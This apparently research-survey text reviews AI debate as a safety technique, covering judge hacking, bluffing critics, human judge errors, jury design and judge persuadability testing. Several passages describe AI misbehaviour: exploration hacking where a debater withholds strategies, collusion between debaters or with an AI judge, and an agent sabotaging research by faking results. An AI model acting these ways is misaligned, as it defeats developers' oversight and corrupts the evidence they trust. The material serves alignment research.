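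Kenton and colleagues emphasise how difficult the problems are. Wells and colleagues' debaters had nearly mastered their problems, so the researchers seem to have held them back by limiting how long they could reason. Easy problems could also encourage judge hacking, because a critic rewarded only for attacking will often have no real error to report.

The length limit may matter more. Kenton and colleagues saw Bob take over when they didn't restrict critiques, which is close to what Wells and colleagues saw. Having the last word seems to explain less, since Bob also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Only an experiment that changed these features one at a time could settle which matters more.

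Wells and colleagues are cautious about their own gains because they had one run per condition and had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the version without a critic. They suggest penalising Bob when Alice can show that a critique is spurious, or making both sides give their final statements at the same time. They worry, though, that blocking one trick will just expose another.

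It's unclear how much the critic itself needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and picking the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this increased the share of solutions the judge accepted but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most successful critiques brought only small gains that weren't statistically significant. Kenton and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from preliminary runs, in which a critic that didn't train with Alice gave no benefit.

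Wells and colleagues argue that a dishonest Bob is acceptable if users only ever see Alice's answers. This is less reassuring when Alice and Bob are the same model, because the parameters that produce Alice's answers have also been trained extensively to bluff, and nobody has shown that the bluffing stays confined to Bob's role.

### Human errors that follow a pattern

Random mistakes by a human judge are fairly easy to handle because asking more people averages them out, but consistent mistakes are harder because a debater can learn what they are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input as one of the conditions debate needs to reward the right behaviour.

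Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that it might be enough to know which questions people can't judge confidently, and that these could be found by comparing individual verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote. These questions are harder to find when most people make the same mistake.

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving proposed a way to handle human errors when no one knows which answers are wrong. The proposal assumes that people wrongly answer at most a small fraction *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution *μ*. One debater, Bob, may choose any set of questions that makes up at most *ε* of *μ* and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only with an argument that would survive any errors on that scale.

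The judge who thinks 91 is prime is wrong about one number in 128, or 0.8%, and that error let Alice win with a false count of 32 primes. With *ε* at 1%, Bob may overrule the judge on one number, so he chooses 91 and Alice's count fails.

But Bob can also abuse this power. If Alice gives the true count of 31, Bob can overrule the judge on 97, which is prime, and she loses. Under this rule, nobody can establish the exact count. Alice can still safely claim that there are at least 25 primes, since one changed answer makes no difference. Like the protocols for obfuscated arguments, this one protects against false conclusions but gives up true ones that are fragile.

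It also has to stop Bob from overruling too many human answers. Every question and replacement answer would be far too much to list, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. The copy shows whether Bob would reject the human answer to any question, and testing it on questions drawn from *μ* shows whether it rejects too many. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which might be very hard.

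The choice of *μ*, the distribution of questions, is a bigger problem. If we pick numbers below 128 at random, the judge is wrong less than 1% of the time. But debaters who know that the judge is wrong about 91 will steer every debate to that number, and the error rate on the questions the judge faces could be 100%. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions that people receive from the one that trained debaters produce. Developers can observe the debaters' distribution, but they would still have to assume that people are reliable on it.

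A reader raised another difficulty, using the analogy of an oracle that answers questions about computer programs. If Bob sees the main question before choosing which answers to overrule, the relevant answers may be such a small fraction of all possible answers that he could overrule every one. Questions about the Django patch, for example, would easily fit within 1% of everything people might have to judge, so Bob could overrule any answer that an argument about the patch relied on.

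The same reader asked how anyone could measure *ε* on questions with no known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judges with teams of experts who have much more time. Another was to raise *ε* until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. The second method gives as much protection as possible while still letting debate make progress, but that may be less than a developer needs.

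### When a jury helps

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argued that debaters can steer arguments towards a single judge's blind spots. He proposed debate before a jury as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify errors that the jurors share.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains this. If jurors err independently, adding more of them makes the majority more accurate when each is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. For example, a majority vote of 11 jurors is right 75% of the time if each juror is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

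A jury can be much more accurate on average than a single judge and still be easier to exploit. Suppose jurors are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, because they share a misconception. Over all questions, one juror is right 76% of the time and a jury of 11 is right 91% of the time. But if a debater can steer every dispute to the misconception, the single juror is right 40% of the time and the jury 25%.

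Choosing jurors with different misconceptions protects a jury better than adding more jurors. If three jurors share a misconception, the majority is right 35% of the time when a debater exploits it. If only one of the three has it and the others are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 77% of the time. A debater would then need an argument that fools at least two of them.

For this reason, average accuracy isn't a sufficient test of a jury. Carro and colleagues discuss a paper by Voudouris and colleagues, which argues that juries should be judged by how they perform on the worst claims a debater could steer them to. The paper leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse jurors should be, whether they should discuss the case, and whether to combine people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues' panels offer some early evidence, but their debaters defended assigned statements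 and never searched for the jurors' weaknesses.

AI jurors are easy to add, but it is hard to make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of language models as judges, measured the correlation between errors in juries made up of copies of one model. On one benchmark, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. By a standard approximation, 11 votes carry about as much information as 1.05 independent votes when the correlation is 0.95, and about as much as 1.4 when it is 0.7. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. A debater that learns to fool one of these judges will probably fool many of the others.

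## Do the debaters themselves need to be open to argument?

Debaters don't need to be open to argument, because training changes them through the judge's verdicts, regardless of what they concede during a round. They do need to be able to find flaws and strong arguments, try enough arguments in training, and have a reason to oppose the other side.

In an online discussion, a critic of Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety objected that it relied on giving the judge or the debate partner the goal of getting to the truth. A defender replied that the debate partner doesn't need to be given that goal. The idea is to set up a game in which honesty wins, and the theorems about such games assume that the models are capable enough, not that anyone can give them a goal. The defender agreed that the scheme assumes a truth-seeking judge, but didn't see why that was a terrible assumption.

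The defender also conceded two points. First, the theorems often prove that honesty is a winning strategy, but not that it is the only one. If a dishonest strategy also wins, the reward gives a debater no reason to prefer honesty. Second, the strategies that reinforcement learning finds in practice can differ clearly from the ideal ones in the theorems.

By this point the critic and the defender were arguing only about the judge. The critic accepted the assumption for human judges but called it wild for AI judges. Google DeepMind had suggested using the previous generation of AI, already aligned, to judge the next. The critic answered that no current model is fully aligned, and expected each generation to be at best as well aligned as its judge. The defender thought alignment could get worse or better between generations. It could get better because a stronger model is better at finding situations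 where it would misbehave, and developers can train its successor on them.

### What debaters need instead

The first requirement is ability. Bob has to be able to find the flaw in Alice's patch, and Alice has to be able to answer him or write a better patch next time.

Debaters also have to try good arguments during training, because training can't reinforce an argument they never make. Suppose Bob makes eight attempts at each problem. If he raises the decisive objection in one attempt out of ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight contains it. If he raises it in one attempt out of 1,000, the chance is 0.8%.

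A capable model might even deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Bob might, for example, hold back a type of counterargument to keep people from learning about it. This could look like a debater who had nothing left to learn, because the reward stops rising in both cases.

UK AISI therefore wants evidence that a debater isn't passing up much reward, which it calls an exploration guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably playing close to her best. But this works only if Bob plays as well as he can, and he may be a copy of the same model, so he could be holding back too.

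More exploration is useful only with a good judge, because a debater who tries everything is more likely to find any weakness the judge has.

The last requirement is that the debaters really oppose each other. Within one debate, whatever Alice gains Bob loses, so they can't both benefit from a deal. But when one model plays both roles, its total reward is the same whether Bob attacks or goes easy, so the total won't reveal collusion. Training still favours attacking if it compares Bob's attempts with one another, because an attempt that exposes a flaw gets more reward than one that ignores it. If exploration fails and Bob never attacks, though, there is no attack to compare and the collusion can last.

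Giving the debaters opposed rewards protects less against collusion with the judge, who has no stake in which debater wins. UK AISI worries that a model standing in for human judges might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

### The UK AISI safety case, premise by premise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI's 2025 sketch of one is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on tasks that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent by debate before deployment and keep training it during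 deployment on debates about its actions.

The argument rests on four main claims. The table splits the first two, because their parts concern different participants.

| Premise | Mainly concerns | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Good debaters exist that need only a realistic amount of computation | The trained system | Arguing well takes far more computation than the system has |
| 1b. Training has found debaters close to the best possible | The training process | Training gets stuck, or the debaters hold back |
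| 2a. Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument would | The training process, through the rules of debate | Obfuscated arguments win |
| 2b. Examining every argument would give mostly true answers | The judge | The judge has consistent biases, or the truth has no step-by-step argument |
| 3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use | The training process | Retraining comes too late to correct a change in behaviour |
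| 4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | The trained system and its setting | A few well-placed errors are enough |

Only premise 2b requires anyone to respond properly to reasons. It concerns a hypothetical process that sets out every possible argument and reply and has a judge rule on each line of dispute. That would take far too much work, so a debate follows only one of these lines.

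The judge in this process is a model that imitates people, so premise 2b can fail because people are wrong or because the model imitates them badly. Researchers could look for consistent human errors by comparing verdicts with known answers in mathematics, though people might do worse on questions that nobody can verify. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

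A low average error rate is not enough to satisfy premise 4. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, ten or more will occur in about one session in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine sessions and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average error rate. Resetting the datacentre makes coordination harder, but an agent could still pick one session in ten at random. The sketch adds another safeguard. A version of the model trained to check papers debates the final paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

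UK AISI concludes that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and calls the missing exploration guarantees a major gap.

### Does it matter what a debater believes?

Experimenters often assign each debater a side, so one of them may have to argue against its own view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects who wins. The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, as well as reworded versions. The researchers dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145.

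The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one format, both debaters spoke at the same time in each round, and every model argued both sides. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. In the other format, the debaters took turns, and the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in nearly all pairings.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge and the debaters tended to share opinions, so a debater who argued sincerely was usually defending the side the judge already favored. The judge seems to have relied heavily on its own opinion, since it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating.

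This explanation also fits a separate comparison, in which GPT-5-chat compared single arguments without knowing what the debaters believed. It rated arguments against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant, and these arguments also tended to cite more evidence, yet they won less often. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they don't know whether this applies to AI systems. Looking only at questions where the judge disagreed with the debater would help separate the effect of sincerity from that of the judge's own opinion.

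Even if sincerity makes models more persuasive, it wouldn't always favour the truth. Two copies of one model usually share its beliefs. When they share a false belief, the debater assigned to the false answer is the sincere one and would have the advantage. These are the questions on which people most need help. Training might also shrink the advantage, since it rewards debaters for winning from either side.

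Letting debaters choose a side has its own problem. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's view, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. The models then often chose the side this judge would like, whereas without a description they rarely departed from their own view. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face an opponent, so the prospect of a rebuttal didn't reliably keep models to their own views. (The real judge had instructions to be objective, so the models were responding only to the description.)

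### When a system has to change its own answer

A group discussion among models does need participants that are open to argument, because a wrong majority stays wrong unless some of its members change their minds. But the same openness allows mistakes to spread.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the accuracy of majority votes in groups of three models before and after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after discussion. On a broad set of exam questions, seven did worse. The largest drop was from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group of one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved, perhaps because members could check one another's calculations. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier.

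More recent models have similar problems. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (October 2026) studied groups of three copies of one small model. In a comparison condition, each copy reconsidered its answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' messages. When a copy changed its answer, the researchers checked what it would have answered before writing any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B would already have given the new answer in 65.4% of the changes it made after reading the others' messages, compared with 22.3% in the comparison condition. The gap was smaller in the other two models. Much of the copies' written reasoning seems to have justified a choice they had already made.

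Discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a simple vote for two of the three models, and by less for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when copies of a model worked alone, so agreement after a discussion will more often mislead anyone who treats it as independent confirmation.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions and attributed 65% to members reinforcing one another's false assumptions. In another 17%, a member gave the right answer, but it wasn't selected as the final answer. In one *SLMJury* (2026) set-up, when Qwen3-4B models disagreed at first, the one that was right gave way to wrong reasoning in 35–40% of cases.

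Making members more stubborn wouldn't solve this. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that members in a minority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one. Groups seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but these corrections contributed most to their accuracy.

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why listening to peers isn't enough. In their model, a member keeps a weight for each possible answer and adds to it whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose its weights total 10, with 6 on the right answer, and it adds 1 for each of four peers, who are each right 60% of the time. On average, the right answer's weight rises to 8.4 out of 14, which is still 60%, so listening alone doesn't help. If the member also examines the arguments itself and adds six more units, five of them to the right answer, its own critique raises its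 belief in that answer to 13.4 out of 20, or 67%.

The researchers trained models on pairs of the models' own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded them for reaching the right answer. Before this training, one round of discussion among five copies of Qwen3-8B lowered average accuracy on mathematics from 54.2% to 53.6%. After it, a round of discussion raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%. On most of the tests, accuracy rose and then fell as discussions got longer, which the researchers attribute to smaller gains in each round and to answers becoming more alike.

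A model that revises its own work after criticism needs the same skill. Its first difficulty is noticing its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives models a wrong answer or faulty reasoning and tests whether they go on to reach the right answer. According to a summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. The rate of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 models that weren't trained for extended reasoning.

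Outside criticism helps models fix errors, especially when it is specific. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted error in 81.7% of revisions without feedback, 84.9% when a user said only that the answer was wrong, and 90.9% when the user identified the problem. But models don't always act on valid corrections. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports cases where errors remained after nine rounds of feedback, some because the feedback was poor and others because the model didn't follow it.

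### What carries over to debate before a judge

In a group discussion, each member argues for an answer and then votes, so it is both an advocate and a judge. The failures above happen when members judge badly. Debate before a judge separates these roles. If Bob adopts Alice's false answer, he loses the round, so training discourages him from giving in. Wynn and colleagues warn that discussion can fail when models have neither the incentive nor the ability to resist persuasive but wrong reasoning. Debate provides the incentive, but the debaters may still lack the ability.

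Some of the habits could still matter at the start of training. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes much of the conformity among models to RLHF, which it argues discourages confrontation and dissent. A model trained this way might at first be reluctant to attack when playing Bob. The reward should correct this if Bob sometimes attacks, whereas an ordinary group discussion doesn't train its members to keep disagreeing.

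The evidence on conformity is more directly relevant to AI judges. A judge model may also settle on a debater's answer before writing any reasoning, in which case its written reasons wouldn't show what persuaded it. Batra and colleagues didn't test judges, but researchers could ask a judge model the same question immediately after it reads a debate.

Conformity can also affect a panel that discusses its verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked models to compare two answers, then swapped the order and asked again. On easy pairs, Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent verdicts 13% of the time when judging alone and 33% when copies of it discussed the answers. Discussion also made a larger Qwen model less consistent on easy pairs, but more consistent on hard ones. Panels of different models that pooled their verdicts without discussion were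 slightly more consistent than their best member. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, but a developer who wants several AI judges has some reason to collect their verdicts before the judges read one another's.

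## How can persuadability be tested and trained?

To test how persuadable a judge is, researchers ask a question, record the judge's answer and confidence, present an argument for a different answer, and ask again. The argument should be sound if the first answer was wrong and unsound if it was right. Repeating this over many questions gives the judge's correction and misleading rates. Researchers can also train a judge on the same questions and arguments by rewarding it for giving up wrong answers and keeping right ones.

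The rates don't show why a judge switched, though. The judge might have followed the reasoning, given way simply because someone disagreed, or been so unsure that the second answer would have been different anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers need matched arguments and several controls.

### A matched pair of arguments

Here is an invented example with two Django patches that a judge initially believes are complete. The defective patch checks whether a value is in `(True, False)`. The complete patch uses `isinstance(value, bool)`, which asks Python whether the value is a boolean. Bob attacks both:

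- **Defective patch:** "Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 passes the check and the filter accepts an integer."
- **Complete patch:** "Python treats booleans as a kind of integer, so 1 passes the check and the filter accepts an integer."

Both arguments start from a real fact about Python and have about the same length and tone. But the argument against the complete patch reverses the relationship between booleans and integers. Every boolean in Python is an integer, but the integer 1 is not a boolean, so the complete patch rejects it. A judge who accepts only the sound argument can't be relying on length or tone.

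This pair shows that an unsound argument can start from a true statement. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) examined this with rumours about six news events, including the Germanwings crash. A test that uses only invented facts would fail to identify judges who check whether each statement is true but not whether the conclusion follows.

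### What the controls are for

| Control | In the patch example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again without an argument | "Is this patch complete?" | The answer would have changed anyway |
| Bare assertion | "This patch isn't complete." | The judge gives way to disagreement |
| Key step removed | "The patch checks whether the value is in (True, False), so the filter accepts 1." | The judge accepts anything that looks like an argument |
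| Matched length and style | The two arguments above | The judge prefers longer or more expert-sounding arguments |
| Swapped order | Alice speaks first in half of the debates | The judge favours whoever speaks first or last |

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) shows why the first control is useful. It asked models questions about images, replayed their first answers, and then either made a false assertion or, as the control, asserted nothing. Across 32,270 challenges, false assertions raised the rate at which models gave in by 6 to 73 percentage points over the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in least but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 was about as hard to mislead and accepted many more corrections. A test that counted only how often models changed their answers would have hidden this difference.

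Tests need several types of bare assertion, because a claim of expertise may work where a plain statement doesn't. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used four wordings of each of five types: a plain statement, an opinion, a strong conviction, a claim of expertise and a claim that others agree.

Removing the key step tests whether the judge notices a gap in the reasoning, which a fluent model may not. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that models could keep up persuasive debates but couldn't show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. This control can mislead when the judge can easily supply the missing step, so it works best when the judge can't. For example, a judge who knows Python might fill in the missing fact about 1 and True, or run the code, and would then be right to switch.

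The questions also need to be matched for difficulty. Judges tend to be wrong about harder questions, so a simple comparison of correction and misleading rates also compares hard questions with easy ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) chose questions based on each participant's earlier answers, and notes that this made some questions appear more often than others. With many human judges, researchers can reduce this problem by using questions that some judges get right and others get wrong.

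*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested one model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, each in five framings that differed only in how the prompt introduced a falsehood. The model answered wrongly for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but for only 3 under a framing labelled "false premise". Since the facts were the same, harder questions can't explain the difference.

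Matching on confidence helps too, but isn't enough. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared beliefs that a model considered equally probable but that differed in how well they persisted across its other beliefs. The less stable beliefs moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. Researchers can deal with unmeasured differences by randomly assigning questions to arguments and controls.

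Finally, the model should have the same role in the test as it will have in training. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), every model was harder to persuade when it assessed a conversation as an outside observer than when it played the person in it.

### How much do the reasons add?

Suppose researchers test a judge and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Wrong answers corrected, out of 100 | Right answers abandoned, out of 100 |
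|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 25 | 25 |
| Argument (sound for wrong answers, unsound for right ones) | 60 | 30 |
| Added by the reasons | 35 | 5 |

The judge gives up 25 answers in each group merely because somebody disagrees. This deference does not help it tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding reasons raises the rate at which the judge is corrected by 35 points and the rate at which it is misled by only 5, so it follows arguments fairly well once we set the deference aside.

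In an actual debate, we can't set the judge's deference aside. If this judge starts with 85% accuracy, its accuracy falls to 68.5%, because sound arguments correct 60% of its wrong answers but unsound ones overturn 30% of its right answers. If training could remove the deference and leave the effect of the reasons unchanged, accuracy would rise to 86%. We could not tell from a test without the bare assertions that deference is the problem.

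The subtraction is only approximate, because it assumes that a judge who would give way to a bare assertion would also give way when reasons accompany it. But a bad argument can be less persuasive than no argument, because it gives the judge something to object to.

The sample is also too small to measure the misleading effect of the reasons. With 100 separate questions in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point effect runs from about −7 to 17 points. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,700 questions per condition. Using the same questions in both conditions would usually reduce this number.

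### Persuasion over several turns

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, ran a test like this on nine models using their DuET-PD benchmark. They chose 1,300 multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects and 946 on safety, and set half aside for training. After a model answered, they told it in three successive messages that a different answer was correct. If the model had been right, they argued for a plausible wrong answer.

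Each message named the supposedly correct answer. Most also appealed to logic, evidence, experts, authorities, or positive or negative emotions, but in one version the messages only asserted the answer. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again but did not keep this check in the conversation. The table gives the results after three messages, averaged over the seven versions.

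| Model and questions | Right at first | Correction rate | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 55.9% | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, knowledge | 43.1% | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 85.2% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, safety | 75.2% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 72.0% | 71.7% | 94.2% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions fell to 27.3% under misleading persuasion. The model had initially answered only 55.9% of the questions correctly, and it abandoned about half of those correct answers.

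They also describe larger models as more stubborn, because GPT-4o accepted fewer corrections than Llama-3.1-8B. That description seems unwarranted on knowledge questions. Llama accepted almost every correction but also almost every falsehood, so its high correction rate doesn't show that it responded to reasons. The case for stubbornness is stronger on safety questions, where GPT-4o kept about three-quarters of its wrong answers.

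After messages with only an assertion, the two GPT models together corrected 78.1% of their wrong answers and abandoned 32.2% of their right ones. Some of this gap must come from the models' own knowledge, since the messages gave no reasons. A model that has overlooked the right answer may recognise it when somebody points it out, so switching after a bare assertion isn't always deference.

Adding a logical argument raised correction by 7.4 points and misleading by 8.1. Adding evidence raised them by 7.7 and 8.7. By this measure, the reasons helped false answers at least as much as true ones. For the seven smaller open models, a bare assertion worked better than every appeal when it was true, and at least as well when it was false.

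But this doesn't show that the GPT models can't tell sound reasoning from unsound. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the appeals, and an automatic check confirmed only that each one supported its intended answer. An appeal for a right answer could have contained bad reasoning, and a careful judge might have been right to ignore it. The experiment measures how models respond to arguments for right and wrong answers, which is a less strict test than comparing matched sound and unsound arguments.

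It also leaves out the opposing debater. Suttle and Lillis point out that research on persuadability has mostly studied one persuader and one listener. A debate judge, by contrast, hears an opponent challenge each argument and usually hasn't already given their own answer in the same conversation.

### The same argument as a rebuttal and side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how much the form of the conversation matters. They asked several models multiple-choice questions and collected pairs of conflicting answers with their reasoning. Then they showed each of eight models another model's conflicting answer in one of two ways. In the conversational version, the other model's reasoning appeared as a user's reply to the model's own answer. In the side-by-side version, the model saw both answers at once and had to pick the more accurate one.

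The researchers also varied how much reasoning the user's reply contained. The table shows averages across the eight models. (The side-by-side figures are averages of the results they report for each model.)

| How the conflicting answer appeared | Correction rate | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 55.7% | 31.1% |
| Reply with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Reply with half the reasoning deleted | 51.9% | 34.3% |
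| Formal reply with only the answer | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% |

Models were less likely to switch answers when they saw the two side by side, whether the other answer was right or wrong. About half of the original answers were right, and accuracy would rise from there to about 62% side by side and 61% after a full reply. The format therefore affected how often models switched much more than how well they chose. GPT-4o mini was an exception and switched more often when it saw the answers side by side.

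This is mildly encouraging for developers who use AI judges, because a debate judge also sees competing answers together. Tests in which a user contradicts a model therefore probably overstate how often the same model would give way as a judge.

Compared with the formal, answer-only reply, full reasoning raised the rate of correction by 34.7 points and the rate of misleading by 28.8, so the reasons again helped wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Deleting half of the reasoning removed less than half of these increases. However, the researchers chose the deleted passage at random, so the key step often survived. Testing whether models notice a missing step would require removing that step on purpose.

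The casual "The answer should be C" also gives no reasons, yet it was far more persuasive than the full argument. If we used it as the bare assertion, the reasons would appear to *reduce* correction by 26.5 points and misleading by 30.5. The casual reply may have been more persuasive because the formal replies included a request that the model consider its earlier analysis. Whatever the cause, an estimate of deference is unreliable unless the bare assertion and the full argument have the same wording apart from the reasons.

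Kim and Khashabi found some sign that quality mattered as well as length. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the reply scored 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning when a model switched, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't. But the replies were ordinary reasoning from models that happened to disagree and hadn't been trained to fool a judge.

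### Revising several beliefs at once

A judge who accepts an argument may have to change more than one belief. Suppose Alice says that an earlier line of code converts integers to booleans, and the judge concludes that the value 1 is harmless. Bob then shows that the line doesn't do this. The judge should drop Alice's claim and the conclusion drawn from it, but keep unrelated beliefs, such as that the patch includes a test.

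Philosophers and computer scientists have a standard theory of changes in belief, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, explains its rules informally. A rational person who learns something new believes it, and adds no other beliefs except those that follow from the new information combined with their earlier beliefs. They avoid contradictions as long as the new information could be true. The wording of the information makes no difference.

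*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models against these and related rules in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they systematically changed more than necessary and disturbed unrelated beliefs. When scenarios required several revisions in a row, models kept relying on withdrawn information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The two models trained for reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but declined faster as revisions accumulated.

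In a debate with several rounds, a judge with these faults might keep giving Alice credit for a point that Bob has refuted. Researchers could test this by adding a decisive rebuttal to a debate and checking whether the judge's confidence returns to what it would have been without the refuted point.

AGM rules don't cover whether the judge should have accepted the new information, though. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists this among the criticisms of the theory, which assumes complete deference to new information. A judge who believed every false bug report and correctly worked out the consequences could pass a test based on these rules. *AGM-Bench* therefore tests how a judge revises its beliefs after accepting an argument, and needs to be paired with a separate test of whether the judge accepts the right arguments.

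### Training a judge in both directions

A model can be trained to resist misleading arguments by showing it many of them and rewarding it for standing firm. If the Training examples include only misleading arguments, however, the model can earn full reward by ignoring every challenge, including valid ones. Training only on good corrections can overcorrect in the other direction, because the model can earn full reward by always giving way.

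Researchers proposed persuasion-balanced training in 2024 to avoid this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Two models discuss a question to which they have given different answers.
2. At several points, a model writes alternative replies, and the discussion continues separately from each one.
3. A program checks which replies tend to lead to the right final answer.
4. Training makes those replies more likely than the alternatives.

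The training favours agreement when the model's partner is right and resistance when the partner is wrong, so the model can't do well by always agreeing or always resisting.

Tan and colleagues tested a later version on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o mini wrote ideal replies to the messages in their benchmark, refuting arguments for wrong answers and agreeing with arguments for right ones. The researchers paired these with Llama's original replies and used direct preference optimisation to train Llama to prefer the ideal ones. They also rewarded the right answer to the multiple-choice question after each exchange. For comparison, they trained another copy only to resist, and prompted a third to be cautious but accept correct information.

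| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: correction rate | Knowledge: misleading rate | Safety: correction rate | Safety: misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Trained only to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained in both directions | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

A model trained only to resist persuasion almost never changed its answers to safety questions. Training a model both to resist and to accept persuasion worked much better on those questions, since the model became far harder to mislead and still accepted about as many corrections as before. The prompt helped a little on safety questions and hardly at all on knowledge questions.

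On knowledge questions, the balanced model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its right answers. A judge with these rates would gain from a debate only if its initial accuracy was below about 55%. The misleading messages on safety questions argued for unsafe answers, so the model could have made its large improvement there by learning to agree with safe answers and reject unsafe ones without weighing the reasons.

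Overcorrection also occurs outside factual questions. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one model held money and another tried to persuade it to give some away. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on conversations in which the assistant was always the persuader and so almost never refused a request. After this training, Qwen3-8B gave away 83.5% of the money when it was the holder, up from 12.4%. In a separate experiment, training only on refusals reduced the share given away from 90.6% to zero.

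The result is a reason for caution about debate, although giving away money isn't the same as changing a factual belief. If one model learns to argue and also serves as the judge, practice at persuading others could affect how easily others persuade it. Developers could test for this by measuring the judge's correction and misleading rates before and after debate training.

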